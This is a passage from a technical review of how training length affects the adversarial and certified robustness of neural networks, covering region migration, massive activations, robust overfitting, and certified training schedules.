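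In a network with two inputs and two first-layer neurons, max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂), the neurons' borders are the two axes, which divide the input plane into four regions. A second-layer neuron switches on when the outputs of these two sum to more than 1. Its border is the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 where both inputs are positive, the vertical line x₁ = 1 where x₂ is negative, and the horizontal line x₂ = 1 where x₁ is negative. The borders of later neurons bend in this way wherever they cross the borders of earlier ones.

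The SplineCam tool computes the regions exactly on a two-dimensional slice of the input space. In *On the Geometry of Deep Learning*, Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk (2024) used it on a five-layer network that classifies 64 × 64 pixel cat photos. Even a small part of one slice contained a huge number of regions, and their density varied from place to place. Counting every region around an image in all 4,096 dimensions is intractable.

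### Counting the neurons that switch near an image

Humayun and colleagues therefore count neurons instead of regions. Their measure, local complexity, works as follows:

1. Choose P random directions at right angles to one another, and a radius r. The usual values are P = 25 and r = 0.005.
2. From the image x, move a distance r forwards and backwards along each direction. This gives a frame of 2P points, usually 50.
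3. Pass all the points through the first layer's affine map.
4. Count the neurons whose input, before the ReLU, is positive at some of the points and negative at others.
5. Apply the ReLU, pass the results to the next layer and count again.
6. Add up the counts for all layers, and average the totals over many images.

In the first layer, the count is exact for the solid shape with these points as corners, because a flat border can't cut through such a shape without separating some of its corners. In later layers the count is approximate, because the earlier ReLUs have bent the shape but the method treats it as if it still had straight sides. On 20 checkpoints of a three-layer MNIST network, the approximate counts followed the same trend as exact region counts from SplineCam.

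The frame is tiny compared with the ball an attacker can search. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.03 moves it a straight-line distance of 0.03 × √784 = 0.84, about 170 times the frame's usual radius. Local complexity also ignores labels and margins. A low value means the network is close to affine right next to the image, but the image could still have an adversarial example within ε.

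### Fall, rise and second fall

Local complexity around the data usually fell soon after training began, then rose, generally until the network had fitted its training data. It then fell again, always starting before the late rise in test accuracy or accuracy under attack. The first fall did not occur in networks that started with unusually large weights.

Short experiments can end before the last phase. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Zhu et al., 2020) tracked an upper bound on the number of linear regions around data points over 20 epochs. The bound fell for several epochs and then rose, which matches the first two phases.

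During the second fall on MNIST, local complexity dropped around both the data and random points, so the borders had to be gathering somewhere else. Humayun and colleagues used SplineCam on slices through three training images and found the borders crowded around the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. They call this movement of borders toward the decision boundary "region migration". Late in one run, two squares near the decision boundary contained 88,362 and 123,156 regions, while two squares of the same size further away contained 32,018 and 33,273.

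Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, found a similar movement with a different measure. They trained small networks to classify breast tumours from 30 numerical features, then counted how many times neurons switch on or off along the straight line between two held-out cases. After 300 epochs, the count had fallen by 24.1% between two malignant cases and by 22.5% between two benign ones, but had risen by 18.6% between a malignant and a benign case. It fell by only 4.3% between random points unrelated to the data. For each of the three kinds of real pair, the count changed in the same direction in all 50 combinations of data split and starting weights.

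This is good evidence that training moves borders from within classes to between them, though it comes from one small dataset. It isn't evidence of a late phase, because the gap opened steadily and had nearly reached its full size by epoch 150 to 300. Özkan and Hirsch didn't test robustness.

### The training runs

The main example is a ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, which Humayun and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each neuron's inputs. They measured training in steps, each a single weight update on one batch of images. Accuracy under PGD began to rise after about 10,000 steps and nearly matched ordinary test accuracy by 200,000. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 200,000 steps are about 256 epochs with a batch size of 64 and about 2,048 epochs with a batch size of 512, the smallest and largest sizes they compared.

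The second example is a fully connected network with four layers of 200 neurons, trained on only 1,000 MNIST images in batches of 200, so each epoch is five steps. Accuracy under attack began to rise after about 10,000 steps (2,000 epochs). Training ran for 100,000 steps (20,000 epochs), far longer than most people train a classifier.

Humayun and colleagues ran PGD with perturbation limits from 0.03 (about 8/255) to 0.20. They used a step size of 0.0156 and took 100 steps on MNIST and 10 on other datasets. Ten steps can move a pixel by at most 0.156, so outside MNIST the attack could not use the full 0.20 limit.

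They saw the same late rise in smaller convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in a ResNet18 on Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet), and in a small GPT-style language model trained on Shakespeare. When they multiplied an MNIST network's initial weights by eight, ordinary test accuracy rose late too. Its accuracy under attack went up and down repeatedly during the second fall, so robustness measured at two late checkpoints could differ considerably.

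The timing depended on the set-up:

| Change | Network and data | Effect on delayed robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size from 64 to 512 | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Earlier |
| Depth from 2 to 6 layers | Fully connected, MNIST | Earlier |
| Width from 20 to 2,000 neurons | Fully connected, MNIST | Earlier |
| Training set from 1,000 to 60,000 images | Fully connected, MNIST | Earlier |
| The same increase, with random labels | Fully connected, MNIST | Later |
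| Batch normalisation added | ResNet18 and a smaller convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Absent or much later |

The effect of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, is unclear. Humayun and colleagues list it as a cause of delay, but also write that it can speed up or slow down region migration, depending on its strength. Patel and Montúfar (2024) found in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* that the late drop in local complexity came earlier with more weight decay.

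### Batch normalisation removes the effect

Batch normalisation takes each neuron's input before the ReLU, subtracts its average over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation. Learned parameters then rescale and shift the result. Subtracting the average pulls the borders towards the data, because among all borders with the same orientation, the one where w · z equals its batch average has the smallest mean squared distance to the batch. This opposes region migration, which moves the borders away from the data.

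When Humayun and colleagues added batch normalisation to the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the first fall in local complexity disappeared, the later values were higher, and accuracy under attack did not rise late in training. In a ResNet18 with batch normalisation, trained on the full ImageNet dataset, local complexity kept rising with no sign of migration.

This is a serious limit on the view, and it makes the title's "always" too strong. Humayun and colleagues write that almost all modern, high-performing networks use batch normalisation. Transformers normally use layer normalisation instead, which works on one input at a time and doesn't seem to prevent the effect.

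### Would moving the borders make a network robust?

According to Humayun and colleagues, region migration leaves large linear regions around the data, where the network's output changes smoothly, and concentrates the sharp changes at the decision boundary. They say they have no theory of why local complexity rises and then falls, or of why the migration happens so late. They observed the migration only with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent.

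There is also a gap in the explanation, because region borders can move while the decision boundary stays where it is. Suppose an image has a single pixel, with one class at 0.2 and the other at 0.8. One classifier's output is 0.5 − x. Another's is 0.3 up to x = 0.49, drops steeply to −0.3 at x = 0.51, and stays there. The second is flat around the data and has all its borders near the decision boundary, as after region migration. But both change their label at 0.5, so they are equally robust. Migration makes a network more robust only if the decision boundary also moves away from the data. (It could make a gradient-based attack fail either way, since a flat function gives the attack little to follow.)

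Patel and Montúfar tried to close this gap mathematically. They repeated the MNIST experiment with 1,000 images, four layers of 200 neurons and initial weights twice the usual size. Late in training, local complexity fell and accuracy under attack rose. Accuracy under attack also rose for fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, though Patel and Montúfar describe those results as limited.

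Their theory uses the total variation, which is the average size of the output's gradient over the data. For a network with one input value, they prove that a small enough total variation rules out adversarial examples. If the output at a point is more than γ, it must fall by more than γ to reach a wrong label, so the slopes along the way must add up to more than γ. If the data have density at least c everywhere in the ball, those slopes contribute more than cγ to the total variation. An adversarial example is therefore impossible when the total variation is cγ or less. This guarantee doesn't apply where the ball includes places with no data, since c is then zero, and adversarial images may well lie in such places.

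For deeper networks with many inputs, Patel and Montúfar connect total variation (TV) to local complexity (LC), which they define slightly differently, as the density of borders around the data after adding small random noise to the offsets. Leaving out small correction terms, the bound is

TV ≤ LC × C / (κL)

where L is the number of layers, κ is a constant set by the noise, and C is the largest Lipschitz constant of the part of the network that follows any layer. Lower local complexity forces the network to be flatter only if C doesn't grow to compensate, and Lipschitz constants tend to grow during ordinary training, as Khromov and Singh found. This happened in Patel and Montúfar's own runs with standard initial weights. Total variation sometimes rose late in training while local complexity fell, and they attribute the rise to larger Lipschitz constants. Accuracy under attack still went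 up, so flatness around the data can't be the whole explanation.

*GrokAlign* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the group behind the original result, looks at the direction of the gradient instead. It considers a linear region where the network has no offset, so the margin is w · x for some vector w. If the region were large enough, the straight-line distance from x to the decision boundary would be w · x / ‖w‖. This distance is at most the length of x, and equals it when w points in the same direction as x. A network could therefore become more robust by aligning its gradients with the images.

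Walker and colleagues prove that a network which minimises its loss under a cap on its gradients, with no offsets at the training points, reaches this alignment. Ordinary training has no such cap, and in one of their runs the gradients kept growing until alignment stopped improving, so they add a penalty on gradient size. If they are right, more epochs alone don't guarantee robustness.

### A few very large activations

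*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect with a stronger attack, AutoAttack, and proposed a mechanism. AutoAttack combines two improved versions of PGD with two other attacks. One of these, Square, doesn't use gradients, but the paper applied it only to images. Accuracy under attack rose late in training in a fully connected MNIST network, a ResNet18 without batch normalisation, two vision transformers and a small GPT, and local complexity fell at about the same time.

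Their perturbation limits were mostly much smaller than Humayun and colleagues'. They used an ε of 0.0025 for the ResNet18 and the vision transformers, which is less than two thirds of one brightness step and a twelfth of the smallest limit in the original experiments. They used 0.03 only for the MNIST network. These results support a late rise in robustness to very small changes in colour images, but they don't confirm that a ResNet18 becomes nearly as accurate under attacks at 0.03 as it is without an attack.

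The proposed mechanism involves massive activations, a few values in a network that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Researchers first described them in large language models. Fahradyan and colleagues found them in all these networks and argue that these activations cause region migration by pushing each layer's input away from the places where neurons switch.

Let z be a layer's input, and consider a neuron with weights w and offset b. The distance from z to the neuron's border is |w · z + b| / ‖w‖. Suppose that entry k of z is massive. The argument makes two assumptions, for some number η between 0 and 1:

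- The other entries of z, taken together as a vector, have length less than η|z_k|.
- For every neuron in the layer, the weight w_k on the massive entry is larger in size than η times the length of the neuron's other weights, ‖w_rest‖.

By the first assumption, the other entries can cancel at most η|z_k|‖w_rest‖ of the massive entry's contribution, w_k z_k. The offset can cancel at most |b|. That leaves

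|w · z + b| ≥ |z_k| (|w_k| − η‖w_rest‖) − |b|

By the second assumption, the bracket is positive, so a large enough z_k takes the input as far from the border as desired. The distance exceeds δ whenever

|z_k| > (δ‖w‖ + |b|) / (|w_k| − η‖w_rest‖)

For a neuron with w_k = 1, ‖w_rest‖ = 2, b = 0.5 and η = 0.1, a distance of 1 requires z_k to be more than about 3.4.

To extend this to a whole network, Fahradyan and colleagues assume residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. Since a ReLU's output is never negative, a positive massive entry can't shrink from one layer to the next. A ball of radius δ around the input can grow by a factor of at most 1 + α per layer, where α is the largest factor by which any layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. If the massive entry is large enough to offset this growth, no neuron switches anywhere in the ball, so the network is affine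 there. The required size rises quickly with depth. With α = 1, its term containing δ is 2,048 times as large at the twelfth layer as at the first.

The second assumption is demanding, since it fails if even one neuron gives the massive entry almost no weight. The theorem also leaves out attention and normalisation layers, so it doesn't cover the transformers in the experiments. And it proves only that the network is affine near the image, which isn't enough to make the image robust.

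Region migration doesn't require residual connections either, because Humayun and colleagues found it in fully connected networks without them. When Fahradyan and colleagues tested an eight-layer network of this kind, massive activations appeared in the first layer and then faded.

Fahradyan and colleagues also examined saved checkpoints of Pythia, a family of language models. They perturbed the vectors that represent the input text and measured how often the model still predicted the next token (a word or piece of a word) correctly. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, accuracy under attack rose as massive activations grew and local complexity fell. These changes came relatively early in training, so the robustness was not really delayed. They suggest that the much larger training set explains the difference, which would fit the earlier onset that Humayun and colleagues saw with more MNIST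 images.

### Zeroing the largest activations

To test whether massive activations are a cause, Fahradyan and colleagues set the largest ones to zero in trained networks and compared the result with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen activations. They measured consistency, the percentage of predictions, correct or not, that stay the same under attack.

| Network | Activations zeroed | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
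|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | None | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
| | Top 4 | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| | Random 4 | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |
| GPT on Shakespeare | None | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| | Top 4 | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| | Random 4 | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | None | 41.21% | 6.64% | 2,483.28 |
| | Top 6 | 21.09% | 0.98% | 3,255.83 |
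| | Random 6 | 40.55% | 6.05% | 2,517.70 |

The rise in local complexity is good evidence that massive activations help keep neurons from switching near the data. In a fully connected MNIST network with residual connections, zeroing the dominant input to the last layer also increased the number of regions in one slice from 3,083 to 4,558.

The effect on robustness is harder to interpret because the GPT's accuracy fell from 63.48% to 25.98% while its consistency fell from 59.38% to 1.95%. Measuring consistency instead of accuracy under attack avoids counting predictions that were already wrong, but a badly damaged network may have small margins everywhere, so almost any perturbation changes its output. Zeroing four random activations is a weak control because they are probably small, and removing them hardly changes the network. A better control would reduce accuracy just as much while leaving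 the massive activations in place.

The vision transformer gives clearer evidence, since it lost about a sixth of its accuracy but nearly half of its consistency. Pythia adds little evidence because it had almost no robustness to lose. The attack changed more than 93% of its predictions even when all its activations were intact.

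## The view that the training objective and the data decide the direction

The evidence for the first two views comes almost entirely from ordinary training. Adversarial and certified training are designed to improve robustness, but more epochs do not always improve it. In adversarial training, accuracy under attack usually peaks early and then falls, though it does not fall when there are enough training images. In certified training, a network may need hundreds of epochs before fast bounds can prove much about it. On this view, the effect of training longer depends on the objective and the dataset.

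### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that minimise

Σᵢ max L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)

where the maximum is over all perturbations δ within the limit. In practice an attack, usually PGD, approximates this maximum for each batch of images.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that after a certain point in training, this loss keeps falling on the training images but rises on the test images. They called this robust overfitting. They mainly measured robust error, the share of test images that the network mislabels under a PGD attack, including those it would mislabel without one. They limited perturbations either by the change to each pixel (ℓ∞), which is the usual limit, or by the straight-line length of the whole change (ℓ2).

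| Dataset | Perturbation limit | Lowest robust error | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 limit, stopping early cut the robust error from 31.1% to 28.4%. The final figures are averages over the last five epochs, and the ImageNet figure is rough because the error fluctuated widely between those epochs.

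The lowest errors are slightly optimistic because Rice and colleagues picked the best epoch using the test images. To measure the effect, they held out 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images and used those to choose the checkpoint instead. The chosen network had a robust error of 46.9%, only 0.2 percentage points higher than the best checkpoint of the same run.

The effect is large enough to have distorted comparisons between training methods. The reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10 that made TRADES seem clearly better than PGD training came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. PGD training did about as well as TRADES when both were stopped early.

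Part of the rise in robust error could come from images that the network starts to misclassify even without an attack. In one CIFAR-10 run from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023), ordinary accuracy fell from 84.41% at the best epoch to 82.18% at the last, and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 54.57% to 44.89%. The share of test images that the network classified correctly without an attack but misclassified under one therefore grew from 29.8% to 37.3%, which accounts for about three quarters of the loss in robust accuracy. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) follows individual test images and finds the same pattern. With PGD training, 10.21% of test images were robust at the best checkpoint but not at the last, and with TRADES the share was 7.32%. The networks generally still classified these images correctly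 without an attack.

Several remedies don't remove the decline. Rice and colleagues found that wider networks were more robust at both the best and the last checkpoint but still lost robustness between the two. They also tried penalising large weights and altering the training images with two methods called cutout and mixup. Even after they tuned the strength of each method, final robust errors ranged from 48.8% to 55.2%, all worse than the 46.9% from early stopping. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that changing the optimiser didn't prevent the decline either. Muon reached about 40–44% accuracy under several kinds of attack by epoch 10 to 15, when standard gradient descent was still at 25–35%, but robust overfitting set in later.

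The perturbation limit matters more. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares CIFAR-10 runs with limits of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255. Overfitting was severe at the larger limits and much milder at 2/255. Two people who both run "adversarial training for 200 epochs" could reach different conclusions about long training because they chose different limits.

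### The drop in the learning rate

In the main CIFAR-10 run by Rice and colleagues, the learning rate dropped at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error fell sharply just after the first drop, reached its minimum, and then rose for the rest of the run. The smaller steps plausibly let the network first fit patterns that also hold for test images, and then fit details of particular training images.

Rice and colleagues tested whether the sudden drop in learning rate caused the overfitting by trying schedules that lowered the rate more gradually. The error curves became smoother, but the networks still overfitted, and the best checkpoint under each gradual schedule was worse than the best under the sudden drop. The sudden drop seems to produce both an unusually good checkpoint and the decline that follows it.

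Overfitting can also occur without a drop in the learning rate. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, kept the learning rate fixed and saw robust test error fall and then rise in medium-sized and large networks. The schedule therefore affects how low the error gets and when it starts to rise, but something else must cause the rise.

### Labels that no longer fit the images

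Dong and colleagues suggest that wrong labels are the cause. Ordinary networks overfit badly when some of their training labels are wrong, because they memorise the mistakes late in training. Adversarial training starts with correct labels, but it gives each perturbed image the label of the original, even though the perturbation may have made the image more ambiguous.

Suppose an attack changes a set of cat images so that careful observers would call each one a cat with probability 0.9 and something else with probability 0.1. Adversarial training still labels them all "cat". Dong and colleagues treat this as equivalent to at least 10% label noise, because labels drawn from the observers' judgements would differ from the assigned ones a tenth of the time. The distortion is slight for any one image, but it affects every image in the training set.

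They also derive a lower bound on the noise. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the training set grows, it is

noise ≥ (ε/2) · (1 − q) · (σₘ/L) − (ε²/4) · σ_M

Here q is the data quality, the average probability that the assigned label is right for an unperturbed training image. L limits how fast that probability can change as the image changes, and σₘ and σ_M are the probability's smallest and largest curvature inside the ball. For small ε, the bound grows with ε and shrinks as q rises, which would explain why overfitting is mild at ε = 2/255.

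The result is limited as a proof. It requires σₘ to be positive, which means the probability of the correct label must curve upwards in every one of thousands of directions, and there is little reason to expect this of real images. The negative term also grows with ε², so when ε is large the bound can drop below zero and guarantee nothing.

The experiments are more persuasive. Dong and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to perturb 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then ran *ordinary* training on those fixed images. With perturbations of 16/255, test error fell and then rose, as in robust overfitting. This didn't happen when they trained on the original images or on images with random noise, even at 80/255. Overfitting therefore doesn't require the attack to change as the network does, which is what happens in adversarial training. Adversarial training also overfitted less when they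 kept only the training images that a group of networks classified most confidently.

If label noise is the cause, very long training should eventually help again, because the test error of ordinary networks trained on noisy labels often falls a second time. Dong and colleagues trained networks of several sizes for far longer than usual. In a large network, robust test error fell, rose, and began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. In a medium-sized network it fell and then rose, and in a small one it only fell. So with the same objective and dataset, extra epochs can raise or lower robust test error, depending on the network's size and how long it has already trained.

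Researchers still disagree about the cause. The 2025 paper on cross-class features attributes the decline to features that several classes share, while the 2026 paper on distillation attributes it to memorised noise in the images, which an attacker can then exploit. Both explanations could be true, and in both the network fits something in its training data that doesn't carry over to new images.

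### A sudden collapse in single-step training

PGD training is slow because it runs a many-step attack on every batch. A faster version uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single large step. It works well at first, but in some runs the network abruptly loses its robustness partway through training. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, which is distinct from robust overfitting.

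*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) examines such a collapse using checkpoints saved every 100 batches, much more often than the usual once per epoch. Accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 44% to 11%, and the steepest part of the fall took 75 batches. Meanwhile, ordinary accuracy rose, the network still resisted the single-step attack used in training, and the training loss showed no sign of a problem.

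The experimenters also kept a running average of the weights, and the network with the averaged weights stayed robust throughout the run, even when the network with the unaveraged weights did not. Robust overfitting, by contrast, develops over many epochs and also affects PGD training. In single-step training, two checkpoints from neighbouring epochs can differ more in robustness than the best and last checkpoints of a PGD run.

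### Enough data removes the decline

If the network is fitting peculiarities of its training images, more images should delay or prevent the decline. Wang and colleagues tested this with up to 50 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, made by a diffusion model (a type of image generator) trained only on CIFAR-10. They trained networks for 400 epochs with TRADES at ε = 8/255, chose the best epoch by accuracy under PGD on held-out images, and measured accuracy under AutoAttack at that epoch and at the last.

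| Generated images | Best epoch (of 400) | Accuracy under attack, best epoch | Accuracy under attack, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% |

The best epoch moves steadily towards the end of training as the number of images grows, and the decline disappears from about 500,000 generated images onwards. This is the strongest evidence for the third view, because long training went from harmful to harmless while everything except the data stayed nearly the same.

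Longer training became helpful with 20 million generated images. In a second set of runs, which used larger batches, the best epoch without generated images was 86 of 400. Doubling the run to 800 epochs barely changed the best epoch, which was 88, and lowered the best accuracy under attack from 54.57% to 53.13%. With the 20 million images, the best epoch was 370 in a 400-epoch run and 2,358 in a 2,400-epoch run. Final accuracy under attack rose from 63.84% in the shorter run to 67.30% in the longer one, and the attacked share of the test set fell from 27.6% to 25.2%.

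In these experiments, Wang and colleagues define an "epoch" as 50,000 training images, whatever the size of the dataset, so that the computing time stays equal. In the runs with 20 million generated images, each epoch used 10,000 original images and 40,000 generated ones. The network had therefore seen the average generated image 0.8 times after 400 epochs and 4.8 times after 2,400. An epoch usually means one full pass over the training data, so even the longest of these runs lasted only a few ordinary epochs on most of its data.

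Repetition alone doesn't seem to make long training harmful. In the 2,400-epoch run, the network saw each original image about 480 times on average, more than five times as often as it had by the best epoch of the run without generated images, and it didn't overfit. Repeating some images seems to be harmless when they make up a small part of a varied set.

Image quality matters too. The generator builds each image over several steps, and fewer steps give worse images. With a million images, accuracy under attack was 57.78% when they were made in 5 steps and 63.35% when they were made in 20. To make that experiment's standard set of a million, Wang and colleagues generated five million images and kept the 20% that a classifier scored highest in each class. This probably removed many ambiguous images, so the benefit may come partly from cleaner labels, as Dong and colleagues' account would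 predict, and not only from having more images.

Real photographs have a similar effect. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled photographs, using labels from an ordinary classifier. Robust error no longer climbed steadily, but it fluctuated widely late in training. It averaged 47.1% over the last five epochs, with a spread of more than four points, while the best single epoch reached 40.2%.

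### Certified robustness falls as well

All of these results come from attacks, so the decline could in principle reflect how well PGD works on different checkpoints. Certification gives an independent check. Nandy, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, compared adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks that had stopped early with others that had trained on and overfitted. Their method was randomised smoothing, which works very differently from bound propagation:

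1. Add random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image many times (100,000 in this case), and record how the network labels each noisy copy.
2. Take the most common label as the prediction of a new, "smoothed" classifier.
3. Estimate a lower limit p_A on the probability of that label and an upper limit p_B on the probability of the next most common one.
4. The smoothed classifier's prediction can't change within a straight-line distance of R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

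With σ = 0.5, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a radius of 0.64, and probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 give 0.26. Since the probabilities are estimates, the certificate holds only with 99.9% confidence.

Adversarially trained networks are inaccurate on images with this much noise. One classified only 16.1% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly at σ = 0.5. Nandy and colleagues therefore first recomputed the averages and standard deviations in its batch normalisation layers from noisy images, which raised its accuracy to 62.4% without further training.

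The overfitted networks had lower certified accuracy than the early-stopped ones, and the gap was wider at larger radii. This makes it unlikely that robust overfitting is just an artefact of PGD. However, the certificate covers a smoothed version of the attacked network with altered normalisation layers, and it holds within an ℓ2 radius even where training used an ℓ∞ limit. The overfitted networks might have lower certified accuracy simply because they handle random noise less well. The experiment also compares only two stages of training, so it doesn't show how the certified fraction changes from one checkpoint to the next.

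### Attacks that training did not include

The direction can also depend on the attack used for testing. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested networks against nine types of attack, including colour changes and small shifts in pixel positions, each at 20 strengths. They scored a network by its accuracy under each attack as a percentage of the accuracy of a network trained against that attack.

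One experiment used adversarial training with perturbations limited by a measure of how different two images look to people. Over the course of training, the average score across attacks generally rose, but the worst score fell because of elastic attacks, which warp the image as if it were printed on rubber. For every other type of attack, even the worst score improved. An evaluator who tested only elastic attacks would conclude that longer training had made the network more vulnerable, and one who left them out would conclude the opposite.

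### How certified training tightens the bounds

Adversarial training does nothing directly to make proofs easier, whereas certified training puts the verifier's bound into the loss. In the version by Gowal and colleagues, each training step uses IBP to find an interval for every logit. It then builds a set of worst-case logits ẑ, with the correct class at the bottom of its interval and every other class at the top. The loss is

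L = κ · ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(ẑ, y)

where z is the network's ordinary output, y is the correct label, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, and κ sets the balance between fitting the data and proving robustness.

Suppose a two-class network gives an image a logit of 3.5 for the correct class and 1 for the other. The ordinary loss is about 0.08. If the IBP intervals are 2 to 5 for the correct class and −1 to 3 for the other, the worst-case logits are 2 and 3, and the loss on them is about 1.31. With κ = ½, the total loss is about 0.70, nearly all of it due to the bounds. Training can lower the total by increasing the true margin, or by changing the weights so that IBP overestimates less and the intervals become narrower.

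This second route separates certified training from the other two objectives. At each layer, IBP multiplies the widths of its intervals by the absolute values of the weights, so minimising the loss favours weights that widen the intervals less. Gowal and colleagues found that networks adapt to the bound surprisingly well. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, IBP alone gave a verified error (the share of test images either misclassified or not proved robust) of 2.92%. A slower, exact solver reduced this only to 2.23%, a difference of about 69 of the 10,000 test images. Before this, many researchers had assumed that better certified networks would require training with tighter bounds, which take more computation.

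### Why the schedules were long

The full loss is hard to minimise from the start, because the bounds of an untrained network are loose. A network that ignores its input has intervals of zero width and is perfectly robust, but it can only guess, so with ten classes its loss is ln 10, or about 2.3. If loose bounds put the initial loss far above that, the quickest way to reduce it is to shrink the weights towards such a network.

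Gowal and colleagues avoid this by changing the objective gradually. They raise the perturbation limit slowly from zero to its target, and describe this gradual increase as necessary. At zero, ẑ equals z and the loss is the same as in ordinary training. Meanwhile, they lower κ from 1 to ½, so the network learns to classify before the bounds have much weight in the loss. They also found that networks generalised better when the target was larger than the ε used for testing.

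An early checkpoint from such a run has therefore trained for fewer epochs than a later one and on an easier problem, with a smaller ε and less weight on the bounds. If its certified fraction at the final ε is low, the reason may be that it hasn't yet trained with that ε and the final weight on the bounds.

The schedules grew to hundreds or even thousands of epochs, but later work showed that much of this length was avoidable. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), Zhang, Chen and colleagues proposed CROWN-IBP, which uses IBP for the hidden layers and a CROWN backward pass for the final margin. This gives tighter bounds while ε is still rising. Across different lengths of the rise, CROWN-IBP was more stable than plain IBP and generally reached lower verified error. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021), Shi, Wang and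 colleagues chose initial weights that keep the intervals from exploding, added batch normalisation to every layer, and penalised loose bounds while ε was rising. With 160 epochs in total, they reached a verified error of 65.03% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, lower than the 67.96% that Gowal and colleagues had reported.

So the long schedules served partly to compensate for bad starting conditions. Certified training needs time to tighten the bounds, but how much depends on the initial weights, the architecture and the bounding method, and no particular number of epochs makes a network verifiable.

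### Robustness and certification during one run

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, followed a single network through certified training, which few others have done. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST for 100 ordinary epochs, then for 100 epochs with a certified method of Wong and Kolter, which constructs a convex shape containing every output the network can produce from inputs in the ball. They raised ε from 0.01 to 0.1 over the first 50 certified epochs. They saved the network after every epoch and tested some of these checkpoints on 50 test images.

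They estimated what fraction of the ε-ball consists of adversarial examples, rather than asking whether one exists. Plain random sampling would almost never hit one, so they used adaptive multi-level splitting. This method draws many random points from the ball and keeps the fraction with the smallest margins, typically a tenth. It then copies these points and moves the copies around at random, without letting their margins rise back above the cut-off. Each round narrows the search by a factor of ten, and the method repeats until some margins reach zero. If that takes six rounds, about a millionth of the ball is adversarial. The search stops if the estimated fraction falls to e⁻²⁵⁰, or roughly 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

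The three perturbation limits they tested gave three different trends:

- At ε = 0.1, adversarial examples were already extremely rare for most images before certified training began.
- At ε = 0.2, they became rarer as certified training went on.
- At ε = 0.3, they began to become *more* common after about 20 epochs.

If ε rose at a constant rate, it was about 0.05 at epoch 20, so training for robustness to small perturbations was making the network less robust to perturbations six times as large. As with elastic attacks, the test used perturbations that the training objective didn't cover. The result comes from one network and 50 images. A larger adversarial share of the ball also doesn't necessarily mean that more images are vulnerable, since one adversarial example is enough to make an image vulnerable.

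Webb and colleagues also tried to certify the same 50 images with Wong and Kolter's method, which needs more memory when a network has more unstable neurons. At ε = 0.2 and 0.3, it ran out of graphics memory at every epoch. At ε = 0.1, it ran out at every checkpoint before epoch 32, so it couldn't determine whether the images were robust at those checkpoints. By epoch 32, certified training had made enough neurons stable for the method to compute certificates at 0.1. Verification therefore became easier over the same period in which robustness at 0.3 was getting worse.

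This is the closest thing in the literature to a record of attack and certification results along one training run, but it has gaps. The random search can miss adversarial examples that occupy a tiny part of the ball. It found almost none at 0.1 before certified training, but a gradient-based attack might have found many, so the result doesn't show that the network was robust there.

### The limit of the tightening

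Networks with very tight IBP bounds are usually less accurate, so modern certified training doesn't make the bounds as tight as possible. The six networks from the 2026 verification competition were trained with MTL-IBP, whose loss is a weighted mixture of the loss under attack and the IBP loss. Reducing the weight on IBP lets the network fit the data more freely, but leaves more of the proof to branch and bound afterwards.

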